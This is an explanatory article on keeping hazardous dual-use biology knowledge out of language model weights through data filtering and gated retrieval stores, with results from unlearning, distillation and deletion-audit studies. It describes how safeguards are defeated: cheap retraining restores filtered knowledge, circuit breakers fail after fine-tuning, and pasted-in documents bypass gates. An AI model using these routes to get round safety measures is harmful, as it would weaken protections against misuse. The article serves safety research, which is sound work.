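# Keeping hazardous knowledge in access-controlled retrieval stores, and how distillation moves it into model weights

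## Background: knowledge in weights and knowledge in a document store

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It computes each prediction from its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Because the training text contains facts, a trained model can state many of them from its weights alone, without a document to draw on. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. A model can also use text supplied with the question, such as passages that a search program has retrieved from a collection of documents.

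The distinction matters for hazardous knowledge, information that could materially help someone cause serious harm. Much of it is dual use, meaning it also has legitimate uses. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of virology, which helps people make vaccines but might also help someone design a pathogen. A model that contains this knowledge could help with either, but removing it would make the model less useful to vaccine researchers. A developer could instead keep the knowledge out of the weights and put it in a gated store, an external document collection that the model can search only for users with permission.

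### How facts get into the weights

During training, a program takes a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely, repeating this an enormous number of times. Facts enter the weights through these small adjustments, and nobody writes them to a particular place. A fact that appears in thousands of documents gets far more adjustments than one that appears twice.

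Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the result by asking models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checking whether the references were real. Across 16 models from four families, the number of weights and the amount of published work on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality. Their explanation is that a model meets far more concepts than it has independent directions in which to represent them, so the representations overlap and interfere. Roughly, a model recalls a concept when

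s(f) > 1/√N

where f is how often the concept appears in the training text, s(f) is the strength of its signal, which grows with f, and N is the number of dimensions available for storing facts. More text on a topic raises the left side; a larger model lowers the right. Smith and colleagues offer this as an account that fits their data, not as a derivation. If it is about right, an obscure laboratory detail is less likely to be in the weights than a textbook fact, but a larger model trained on the same text will hold more of both.

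### Why nobody can delete a fact there as in a database

A database stores each fact at a known location, so a clerk can remove a supplier's phone number by deleting its row. Backups aside, no later query will return it. A model's weights have no separate record of each fact to delete.

The nearest thing model weights have to an address for a fact is much coarser: a single neuron tied to one person or place. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for such neurons and found usable ones for 131 of 200 well-known entities in the model Qwen2.5-7B. When they reversed and amplified the signal of the Barack Obama neuron, a score for recall about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. But the neuron is an access point to the whole entity, so suppressing it cannot remove Obama's birthplace and keep his profession.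 The effect was also weaker in the six other models they tried.

Finding where a model stores a fact also does not settle how to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the layer where a standard tracing method placed a fact gave no useful indication of which layer was best to edit. Edits that do work may suppress the old fact without overwriting it. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied two common editing methods, which can, for example, make a model answer that Marie Curie discovered krypton. Switching off between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer made the original answer more likely than the new one again in 68% to 82% of test cases. Switching off the same set of weights worked for edits to quite different facts, including facts that were not used to choose the set.

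Unlearning methods, which try to remove chosen material from a trained model, have a similar record. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had supposedly lost a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their earlier accuracy on the other facts, which could not be guessed from the ones supplied. Accidental forgetting can also be incomplete. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on twenty invented facts, one after another. When the model later failed every question about a fact, typically 69% of the original rise in that fact's log-probability remained. They note that this does not show that anyone could recover the facts.

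Wherever a model's weights store a fact, removing it is also difficult because other facts can imply it. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but can work it out from their having the same parents. Wang, Niu and colleagues therefore removed the supporting facts too. With one unlearning method on Gemma4-31B, this blocked nearly every route by which the model could infer the target fact, but the share of neighbouring facts on which its answer stayed the same fell from 93% to 20%. Removing only the smallest sufficient set of supporting facts raised that share to 84% but left many more routes open. The facts all came from the Harry Potter novels, where the connections are easy to map, and a real scientific field would presumably be harder.

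These results make a model's failure to answer a question poor evidence that the fact has been deleted from its weights, though none of them proves that clean deletion is impossible.

### Open weights, closed weights and the safeguards around them

How much the residue matters depends on who holds the weights. Some developers release open weights, which anyone can download, copy, run in private and train further. A developer who discovers a mistake after such a release cannot recall the copies. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) regard unrestricted modification by later users as the defining problem of open-weight safety. Other developers keep the weights closed and let users reach the model only through an interface such as a website, where the developer can screen inputs and outputs and close accounts.

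The usual safeguards, refusal training and output classifiers, do not remove knowledge from a model. Refusal training rewards a model for declining harmful requests. It changes the weights, but in a way that alters the model's likely response to such requests rather than the facts it has stored. An output classifier is a separate program that reads the answer and blocks it if it looks dangerous, without changing the model. Anthropic, which uses both, acknowledges that they leave the underlying model's knowledge unchanged, so a determined attacker may still get at it by working around them. These safeguards are weaker for open-weight models, because whoever runs the model can leave out the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues also report that at most several hundred steps of further training consistently undid existing attempts at tamper-resistant safeguards.

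### Measuring hazardous knowledge with stand-ins

Testing a model for hazardous knowledge requires asking it questions, but publishing truly dangerous questions and answers would itself be a hazard. Researchers therefore experiment with proxy knowledge, which is safer but correlates with the hazardous kind. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard collection, with WMDP standing for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Specialists wrote four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security to test knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of something dangerous. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled information. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, is the most relevant here.

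According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a high score doesn't show that a model can help, because it may still be unable to combine the facts it knows.

Even high WMDP-Bio scores need careful interpretation. Random guessing among four options gives 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gives 46%. The unfiltered model in their study scored about 50%, only about four points higher than a rule that requires no biology. They therefore made two stricter versions. One drops the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. The other has 1,076 questions and scores each option separately, so the model cannot compare them. A score on either version is much better evidence of what a model knows than a raw WMDP-Bio score, but the questions are still only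 proxies for hazardous knowledge.

### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

A model can look information up instead of relying on parametric knowledge. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave this method its name, usually shortened to RAG. The method has four steps.

1. Before anyone asks a question, the operator builds an index. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. An encoder, itself a small neural network, then turned each passage z into a list of numbers d(z).
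2. When a question x arrives, a second encoder turns it into a list q(x) of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, d(z)·q(x), which gives a high score to passages likely to hold the answer. It keeps the k best, where k is typically five or ten.
3. Software joins the text of those passages to the question and passes both to the model as input.
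4. The model writes its answer from that combined input.

In the original version the model read each passage separately, and the system combined the results, weighting each by how well the passage matched:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x,z)

Here y is the answer and the sum runs over the k passages. Many later systems put all the chosen passages into the input together, including the pipeline in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). That pipeline ends by logging the queries, the retrieved documents and their versions for debugging and compliance, a step the 2020 system did not need.

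Answering a question from retrieved documents does not alter the model's weights, so an operator can change the system's knowledge by changing the documents. Lewis and colleagues tested this with 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018, swapping the document index without retraining the model. The system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with a 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with a 2018 index. When the index and leaders were from different years, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders.

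In the same work, when no retrieved passage contained the answer to an everyday factual question, the system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. Some of those correct answers must have come from the weights. A document store adds to parametric knowledge without disabling it, so researchers test models both closed-book (without the relevant document in the input) and open-book (with it). Only a closed-book test measures the knowledge in the weights alone.

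The designer of an early RAG system decided in advance when it would search. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews newer systems in which the model acts as an agent, deciding as it works whether to search, what to search for and how often. One request can then trigger many searches, and a permission check on the user's opening question would miss most of them, so the check has to happen at the store.

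### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher is given a document before answering and the student is not, training can put the document's content into the student's weights.

Developers have ordinary reasons to move retrieved knowledge into model weights, such as saving storage and computing time. In *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026), a teacher model reads retrieved evidence, and an added memory component learns to provide the same help without searching. O'Neill and colleagues used a simpler setup, giving the teacher and student the same prompt but adding an invented fact only for the teacher. Neither experiment involved hazardous material.

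### Three documents and three readers

Suppose a company stores three documents about an invented process for glazing tiles. Document A is an overview, B describes the equipment, and C contains a secret four-digit kiln setting, 7294, which appears nowhere else. Ana may read all three. Ben may read A and B, and Cara only A. All of them use the same model, which has never trained on any of the documents. Such a model can only guess at the setting, and a guess succeeds once in 10,000 tries, so a correct answer is close to proof that the number reached the model by some route. (WMDP-Bio, with its 46% for picking the longest option, offers nothing so clean.)

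Advocates of gated stores say they have three useful properties. The first is revocation, which means withdrawing knowledge or access so that later queries can no longer use it. If the company deletes C, or takes Ana off C's list of permitted readers, the system will find nothing when she next asks about the setting. The second is that the company can audit use, because the store logs who queried it, when, and which documents came back. The third is per-user gating, which means that different users of one model have access to different documents. If Ana, Ben and Cara type the same question, the system will search three documents for Ana, two for Ben and one for Cara.

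If the company had instead trained the model on all three documents, everyone would have shared one set of weights. It would have needed three models to reproduce the permissions, and with n documents there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of access.

All three claims depend on a control boundary, which is a point that all use of the knowledge must pass through and where the company can refuse it. A closed model's interface is a control boundary for the whole model, but it gives imprecise control over a single fact. The company can shut Ben out entirely, but otherwise it must rely on a classifier to recognize the setting in whatever form an answer gives it. An open-weight model has no control boundary once people have downloaded it. The store's search is a control boundary for the kiln setting only as long as document C is the only place to get it. If Ana copies 7294 into a notebook, or the company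 trains a student model on the answers she received, Ben might learn the number without any search of the store. Deleting C would not stop him, and the log would have no entry under his name.

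## The proposal: a model without the knowledge and a store that supplies it

The tile company could be sure that its model did not know the kiln setting, because nobody had ever published it. A developer who wants a model to know nothing about a dangerous part of biology is in a worse position. Papers, lecture notes and news stories on the subject turn up throughout the training text, among a great deal of ordinary biology that the model ought to learn. So the case for a gated store has to start with training, well before it gets to the store. It has four premises:

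1. A developer can train a model that is ignorant of a hazardous topic.
2. The model stays ignorant when someone trains it further.
3. The model can still use documents on the topic when it has them in its input.
4. The developer can control which users' questions bring those documents into the input.

If all four hold, one model can serve cleared and uncleared users differently. It can use the store to answer a cleared virologist's question, while an uncleared user who asks the same question gets only the answer the model can produce without knowledge of virology.

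O'Brien and colleagues proposed this idea in a four-sentence footnote to *Deep Ignorance*. They had filtered a biological topic out of a model's training text and found that the model could still answer questions about it when given the right page to read. This is a weakness in the defence for an open-weight model. But they point out that it could be useful to a closed-weight provider, who could connect the model to databases of dual-use knowledge for trusted users and withhold them from everyone else. Their experiments, which used proxy knowledge, bear on the first three premises. The fourth is an assumption, because they did not build a store or a permission system.

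### Training a model without the topic

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included a much larger share of scientific papers and worked questions. The models had the same design and amount of training and differed only in which documents the team had filtered out beforehand, so any consistent difference in their knowledge should come from the filtering.

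The main filter uses a list of 6,178 technical terms. The team made the list by having another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, pick out specialist terms from about 15,000 of the papers that Li and colleagues had labelled as proxy knowledge when they built WMDP. The filter flags any document containing two or more of the terms. This takes little compute, since it needs only a text search, but it is crude. The list includes "bioinformatics", "memory b cells" and "taq dna polymerase", an enzyme that laboratories everywhere use to copy DNA. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the filter flagged 98% of the proxy documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were proxy material.

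A second filter, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, checks each document the list has flagged and can restore some of the harmless ones. Even when the team used both filters throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

Most experiments compare an unfiltered model with two filtered ones. For one, the training data was filtered with the term list alone in both phases. For the other, the web pages were filtered with the list alone, and the classifier was added in the final phase. The two proxy-score columns come from the stricter versions of WMDP-Bio, and guessing gives 25% in every score column.

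| Training text | Documents removed (web phase / final phase) | Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | Proxy knowledge, options scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Term list only | 8.4% / 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Term list, with classifier in final phase | 8.4% / 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

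When the models could not compare the options, the filtered ones did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they still scored nine or ten points above chance. That could be test-taking skill, which the stricter questions reduce but may not eliminate, or it could be leftover knowledge. The chance-level scores without options to compare favour test-taking skill, but that format is also harder for models that know the subject, so it might miss a small amount of leftover knowledge. To test whether the filtered models were simply less used to exams, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice items. Both improved by about two points, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

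A bigger reservation is that the unfiltered model did not know much either. To save computing time, the team trained it only until it reached 50% on the original WMDP-Bio. Llama 3.1 8B, a public model of similar size, scored 64.6% on the multiple-choice questions where the unfiltered model scored 43.0%. So the experiment showed that filtering can stop a model from learning a modest amount of proxy biology, but this would be harder with a model that would otherwise have become very good at the subject.

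### Filtering larger models

Several teams published evidence on scale in 2026 that looks encouraging at first. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested models of up to 1.8 billion weights and found that filtering reduced knowledge of the target subject more in larger models. Anthropic's removable modules, which matched filtering at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, showed a similar trend.

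The most detailed results come from protein language models, which train on sequences of amino acids, the units that make up proteins, much as text models train on words. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. In one test, they used the models to predict how mutations affect a protein and compared the predictions with laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 across the filtered models. The filtered models got 36% of the unfiltered models' gain from scale on viral proteins and 99% of it on other proteins.

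"More effective with scale" here means that the gap between a filtered model and its unfiltered twin widens as the models grow. The filtered model still improved at predicting viral mutations as it grew, just more slowly. The risk of misuse depends on what the released model can do, and the gap between it and an unreleased twin is a poor guide to that. The damage was also uneven across viral families. In the largest model filtered of all viral proteins, one family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 78% of the total loss in predicting viral sequences. It was also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that performance on the mutation test had fallen at all.

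According to Smith and colleagues, a larger model needs fewer mentions of a fact to retain it. The 2% of proxy documents that a term-list filter misses might therefore matter little to a model with 6.9 billion weights but a good deal more to one many times that size. The 2026 experiments don't rule this out, since they only included models with up to 5 billion weights.

Premise 1 also has to be about knowledge, as opposed to behaviour. Other teams have filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference is one of precision, since a model can't give the details of a laboratory method it has never encountered, but it can be rude without knowing anything in particular. If they are right, the findings on toxic text are not a major problem for a gated store, because the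 store holds information.

### Training the ignorance away

An obvious threat to Premise 2 is that somebody gets the missing papers and trains the model on them. O'Brien and colleagues did this to their filtered models, using the papers from which the WMDP exam questions had come. They trained for 10,000 steps (each one an adjustment of the weights) on about 305 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. Safeguards that the team had added to a finished model failed after only a little of the same training.

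They also retrained the models on unrelated Wikipedia articles. The filtered models regained none of the hazardous knowledge, while the safeguards added after training broke down again. This may be the more useful result for a gated store. Outsiders can retrain a closed model only if the provider sells that as a service, but the provider itself will keep training the model for many reasons and needs the knowledge to stay out. On this evidence, it will stay out as long as the new training text does not cover the topic, but answers drawn from the store would cover it.

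O'Brien and colleagues describe their aim as tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness, since they don't expect filtering to withstand retraining on an arbitrary amount of good data. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in rented computing time, and conclude that undoing the filtering would cost less than $100. That conclusion is a little hasty, because by O'Brien and colleagues' own account the models were still behind at the end of those runs. But a small organisation could afford to undo the filtering even at ten times the price.

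The protein models recovered almost completely. Training on the missing viral sequences returned performance on viral proteins to the unfiltered level at every model size, and the largest model needed between $47 and $79 of computing. The cost rose steeply with size, and recovery slightly worsened performance on other proteins. Part of the contrast with *Deep Ignorance* may be due to the amount of retraining, since Maiwald and colleagues allowed for about 1.3 billion tokens, roughly four times as many as *Deep Ignorance* did. The comparison is only suggestive because proteins and prose are so different, but it is quite possible that the filtered text models would also have caught up with longer retraining.

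If computing is this cheap, a filtered model's main protection is the difficulty of getting the documents. O'Brien and colleagues make the same point, noting that WMDP, a fairly harmless stand-in, cost more than $200,000 to make. They expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble, but they leave open how much of it an attacker would need.

This causes a problem for the proposal that the footnote does not mention. A gated store is a clean, organised collection of the documents that such an attacker lacks. Someone who stole it could read the documents and also use them to train any open-weight model. A developer who builds a store is relying on its security to protect other people's filtered models as well as its own.

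### Giving the documents back

To test premise 3, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write a multiple-choice question about each. Each question was meant to be one that an expert could answer without seeing the abstract, and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. They then tested the models closed-book and open-book.

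The filtered models scored close to chance when tested closed-book, but nearly matched the unfiltered model when tested open-book. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the best performance may need some knowledge in the weights as well as the text in the input.

This is good evidence that a filtered model can still answer questions from a text it is given, but much weaker evidence that it could help a virologist with virology. Every question came from an abstract that contained the answer, and the model received that abstract. O'Brien and colleagues compare the set-up to RAG with perfect retrieval, with no irrelevant or conflicting passages to sort through. If the questions really are trivial for a layperson with the abstract, a model needs only about the competence of a careful layperson to pass.

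The questions may have been less trivial than the paper suggests. Its appendix prints the instructions to Claude, which asked for challenging PhD-level questions that would take deep understanding and solid background knowledge. If Claude managed to write such questions, the open-book scores mean more than the paper's description of the test implies. But the instructions also required the answer to be in the text, which makes it hard to test much beyond careful reading.

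In the tile company example, a model that reads document C can tell Ana that the kiln setting is 7294. Ana may be more interested in why her glaze keeps cracking at that setting. To explain that, the model would need to know how glazes behave in general, and perhaps to combine several documents that don't mention her problem. The small gap that remained in the open-book test might become large on questions like this.

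The test put the right abstract in the prompt, so it could not measure how hard it is to find the right document in a real store. In newer agent systems, the model writes its own search terms, and a model trained on little of the field's vocabulary may not produce the right ones. This matters more for long tasks that the model does alone than for precise questions from a cleared expert, who could supply the terms.

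However, these were small models without the usual training to follow instructions. A larger and better-trained model would presumably get more out of the same documents, which would help both the cleared user and anyone else who has them.

### When the user brings the document

The scheme depends on the open-book result, because a store is useful only if the model can use the documents retrieved from it. That result also limits the scheme, because the model can use a document whether the store's software supplied it or the user pasted it in. The four premises therefore don't quite support the conclusion without a fifth, that uncleared users cannot get the documents elsewhere. The material in O'Brien and colleagues' own experiments would fail that condition, since the WMDP papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research.

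Anyone can run an open-weight model with their own document collection, bypassing the developer's access controls. The provider of a closed model can screen what users paste in, and might also be able to make the model worse at understanding text about the hazardous topic.

O'Brien and colleagues tried that with a technique called circuit breaking, which trains small sets of add-on weights at several layers of a finished model. The training has two aims. On harmless text, the model's internal signals should stay as they were. On text about the unwanted topic, the add-ons should turn those signals at right angles to the original ones, so that the later layers can make little of them. With circuit breaking added, the filtered models resisted answering correctly even when the answer was in the prompt. The combination also held up better than filtering alone against prompts that contained worked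 examples. (Adding deliberately false biology to the training text, which the team tried as well, gave no clear benefit over filtering.)

Circuit breaking is one of the safeguards that failed after retraining, even on Wikipedia text. No combination of defences worked when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on the proxy papers and then gave them the open-book test.

If a gated store used circuit breaking for everyone, the cleared virologist's model would be unable to read the store. But a closed provider could perhaps switch the add-on weights on for uncleared users and off for cleared ones. An uncleared user who pasted in a paper on the topic would then get little help with it, and outsiders could retrain the weights to get round this only if they stole them or the provider offered retraining as a service. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models with and without circuit breaking,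 though not as two settings of one service. Of the arrangements their results suggest, switching the weights by user looks the most promising for a closed provider, but cleared and uncleared users would no longer share exactly the same model.

### The documents are already public

Much hazardous material is already in libraries and on the web, and restricting access to one copy does not restrict access to the others. O'Brien and colleagues accept that retrieval may undermine filtering where harmful information is easy to search for. They argue that the model probably adds little in such cases, because a person could use the same search tool and read the results.

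That reply is hard to reconcile with their proposal. If a model adds little for a stranger who already has the papers, it probably adds little for a virologist who has them too, and the provider could just give the virologist the papers. If it helps the virologist a lot by explaining and connecting material across hundreds of papers, it could do the same for a stranger who has the public ones. A novice might even gain more than an expert, because a novice has more to learn.

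Restricting access may still be useful, depending on what the store contains. A search engine can replace a store of published papers, but not a store of unpublished results or a collection that specialists have selected, corrected and organised. The $200,000 spent on WMDP gives some idea of how much work selecting and checking can take, even for harmless proxies. So a gate might usefully withhold the organised collection even if a patient person could still find many of the separate facts elsewhere.

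Benchmark scores are a poor way to measure how much safety that provides. A better experiment would give one group of novices a public search engine and another group the same search engine plus a filtered model, then compare how far each gets on a harmless task of similar difficulty. If the second group did much better, gating the documents alone would be a weak control. If the groups did about equally well, the gate would matter mainly for material that isn't public, and it would also be doubtful that cleared users benefit from the model.

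### Knowledge that will not come apart

Another objection concerns premise 1. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues more strongly that in dual-use fields, hazardous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so keyword rules cannot tell them apart. For example, more than half of what the term list in *Deep Ignorance* flagged on the mixed test set was harmless.

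The general-knowledge scores only partly address this concern. Removing more than 8% of the documents lowered the filtered models' MMLU scores by 0.1 to 1.7 points, but most of the exam's 57 subjects have nothing to do with biology. O'Brien and colleagues also calculated a separate score for harmless biology, excluding virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlapped too much with WMDP-Bio. That is reasonable for measuring unrelated knowledge, but it leaves out the subjects where entanglement would do the most damage.

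The protein experiments have a similar limitation. Filtering out viral proteins did almost no harm to performance on other proteins, and in the larger models it slightly improved results on one test of protein structure prediction. Viral proteins can therefore be separated quite well from other proteins, but this is a separation by subject. Vaccine designers need viral proteins too, so filtering out the whole subject also removes its legitimate uses.

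The gated store has an advantage over filtering alone here. The developer can err toward filtering too much, because cleared users can retrieve the lost material. This seems right for facts but is more doubtful for skills. The ability to predict the effect of a mutation comes from training on a very large number of sequences, and more training restored it in the protein models. There may be no document that could restore it through retrieval. Researchers without clearance are left with a model that is poor at a whole branch of ordinary biology.

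*Mark, Don't Erase* proposes keeping the knowledge in the weights. A further round of training puts a special marker before each hazardous sentence, and the model then learns to predict the hazardous answer under that marker alongside a refusal. The paper reports that models refused more precisely when they retained more of the hazardous field. If that holds generally, a filtered model will be worse at recognising dangerous questions, and will either refuse more harmless questions or let more harmful ones through. Letting harmful questions through is less serious when the model has no answer to give. But if the knowledge stays in the weights, anyone who defeats the refusal can reach it, which premise 1 was meant to avoid.

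Filtering may also sacrifice more useful training data as models grow. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied filters that remove low-quality web pages rather than hazardous ones. With enough computing power, using no filter worked better, because large models tolerate junk and can learn something even from very noisy text. If developers are running short of text, 8% of it is a lot to give up, and a more precise filter would be worth paying for. Large models' ability to learn from noisy text also means they may pick up hazardous knowledge from the few documents a filter misses.

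Rathi and Radford suggest that, instead of using a store, a developer might offer the filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. Anthropic regards training a separate frontier model for each group as prohibitively expensive, but Rathi and Radford think the developer could start from the filtered model and train the dual-use content back in at a reasonable cost. This would deal with the entanglement problem better than a store, since trusted users would get the skills along with the facts. But every trusted user would get all of the content, whereas a store lets Ana and Ben have different documents while using the same weights. That advantage of the store depends entirely on premise 4, which none of these experiments tested.

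## Revocation: what deleting a document removes

Suppose the tile company decides that nobody should be able to get the kiln setting from its system any more. "Revocation" could mean at least four different things here:

- Ending a user's access. The company takes Ana off document C's permission list, the list of users allowed to read it, and C stays in the store for anyone else with permission.
- Deleting the document, so that no search returns C for anybody.
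- Making the model unable to answer. Nobody can get 7294 out of the system, whatever they ask.
- Recalling what users already hold, such as Ana's notes and saved answers.

The company can end Ana's access or delete C by changing only the store, and either change takes effect at the next search. Passages already retrieved into an open conversation remain in the model's input, so the company should also close Ana's conversations. Neither change removes copies outside the store, such as those in Ana's notebook or in a student model trained on her answers.

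After a document is deleted, the model may still be able to answer if the same information exists elsewhere, including in its weights. In the tile example, deletion is enough to prevent this because the number appears nowhere else and the model never trained on it. Real documents often won't meet both conditions. An ordinary model with a store attached may have been trained on the same paper, or on several others reporting the same result, and could then answer without the store, as Lewis and colleagues' system sometimes did.

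O'Brien and colleagues dealt with this by filtering whole documents out of the training text. Another approach is to keep the documents but move the facts in them elsewhere.

### Training a model to look facts up

In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The facts were ordinary. The method has four steps.

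1. A large model, GPT-4o, marks the facts in 1,000 documents. After discarding the worst tenth of these annotations, the team trains a smaller model on the rest and has it mark up the whole training text.
2. Each fact goes into a database as a triple, made up of an entity, a relation and a value. One example is (Napoleon, birth date) → August 15, 1769. The full database has 54.6 million triples.
3. The training text now contains a database lookup just before each fact. The model trains on this text in the usual way, except that the looked-up values do not count towards the loss, the error that training tries to reduce.
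4. When someone uses the finished model, it writes an entity and a relation. Software finds the closest match in the database and inserts the value, and the model carries on writing.

The loss in step 3 is

Loss = −Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 0 if that token belongs to a looked-up value and 1 otherwise. (The marker that closes the lookup also gets 0.) Napoleon's birth date appears twice in the marked-up text, once as the looked-up value and again in the original sentence. The second appearance does count towards the loss, but by then the date is already in the model's input, so the model can predict it by copying. Training rewards the model for writing a good lookup and gives it little reason to memorise the date.

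Zhao and colleagues switched the database off to see how much the model had memorised anyway. Their 382-million-weight model's score on completing factual statements fell from 58.1% to 38.5%, which they treat as preliminary evidence that the facts are mostly outside the weights. However, an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text without lookups, scored 52.0%. Compared with that model, the new training removed about a quarter of what the weights could supply. Some of the remaining 38.5% may be guesswork, since a person's name is often a good clue to their native language, but a gated store for hazardous knowledge would need a much lower score with the database off.

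### Forgetting ten invented authors

Zhao and colleagues also tested deletion directly with TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. The model must forget some of the authors, here 5% of the data, and remember the rest. Ideally, it then behaves like a model trained only on the remaining authors. A statistical test compares the two models' behaviour, and a p-value above 0.05 counts as success.

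For comparison, they used NPO (negative preference optimisation), which retrains the weights to make the unwanted answers less likely. NPO lowered the model's performance on other material. Deleting the forgotten authors' entries from the database was enough for the lookup model to pass the test without that loss.

This is a good result, though a p-value above 0.05 means only that the test failed to detect a difference. The set-up also favoured the database, because the starting model, an ordinary Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, could not have known about the fictional authors. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can add new facts through a database, largely keep them out of the weights, and later remove them. A company with unpublished documents is in a similar situation. The experiment provides little evidence about facts that the model learned before anybody built the database.

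The database format is another limit, because a triple can neatly hold a birth date but not an explanation of why a glaze cracks, and much hazardous knowledge is probably more like the explanation. A version from July 2026, *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses this by replacing the triples with short snippets copied from the training text, each linked to its source document. Instead of writing out a query, the model produces a marker where a fact belongs, and the software searches with the model's internal state at that point, which is a list of numbers. These changes let the researchers build an index of about 240 million snippets from Wikipedia, and one of 2.2 billion after adding other web pages.

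Deleting entries again passed the TOFU test without reducing the model's usefulness. The links to source documents should also make it easier to find everything that came from a document such as C. But the snippets are still short, because the annotators looked for the narrowest text that would answer a question.

Feldman and colleagues also switched off the knowledge base, with the following results for models of 360 million weights trained on Wikipedia:

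| Test | Ordinary model | Lookup model, knowledge base on | Lookup model, knowledge base off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA (less well-known people and things) | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore (accuracy of written biographies) | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

The large drops between the last two columns mainly show how much the knowledge base helps, so they are weak support for the paper's conclusion that the method moves knowledge out of the weights. Comparing the lookup model, with its knowledge base off, to the ordinary model is a better test, and only T-REx shows a big reduction there. On the two question-answering tests, the ordinary model stored so little knowledge that there was not much to remove. On biographies, the lookup model did better than the ordinary one even with its knowledge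 base off. Larger models store far more knowledge, so an experiment at their scale would be more informative.

### Auditing 12,228 deletions

The TOFU score cannot explain why a model still gets a particular deleted fact right. The answer might come from the weights, or the search might have found it somewhere else in the database. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, separated these possibilities by asking the 382-million-weight model the same question under three conditions:

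- FULL: the database is intact and retrieval is on.
- DEL-ON: the fact's entry is gone, along with any entry that states the same fact under other names, but retrieval is still on.
- DEL-OFF: the same entries are gone and retrieval is off.

Write a fact as f = (s, r, o), for subject, relation and object, where the object is the right answer. Let Y(f, c) be the model's answer under condition c. Parametric leakage is then

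L(f) = 1 if Y(f, DEL-OFF) = o, and 0 otherwise,

and retrieval-mediated correctness is

R(f) = 1 if Y(f, DEL-ON) = o and Y(f, DEL-OFF) ≠ o, and 0 otherwise.

If L(f) is 1, the weights alone could supply the answer. If R(f) is 1, the model needed the search, even though the entry had been deleted. Averaging each over many facts gives a rate.

Raeesi and Roed tested 2,038 facts, phrasing the question about each in six ways, for 12,228 tests. Some facts came from the database that Zhao and colleagues released. The others came from twelve small databases about countries, politicians and sports, which Raeesi and Roed built in four versions to make deletion harder in different ways.

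| Database | What it contains | Correct when intact | Still correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 54.6 million triples from Wikipedia | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Base | one plain entry per fact | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Alias | the facts under alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% |
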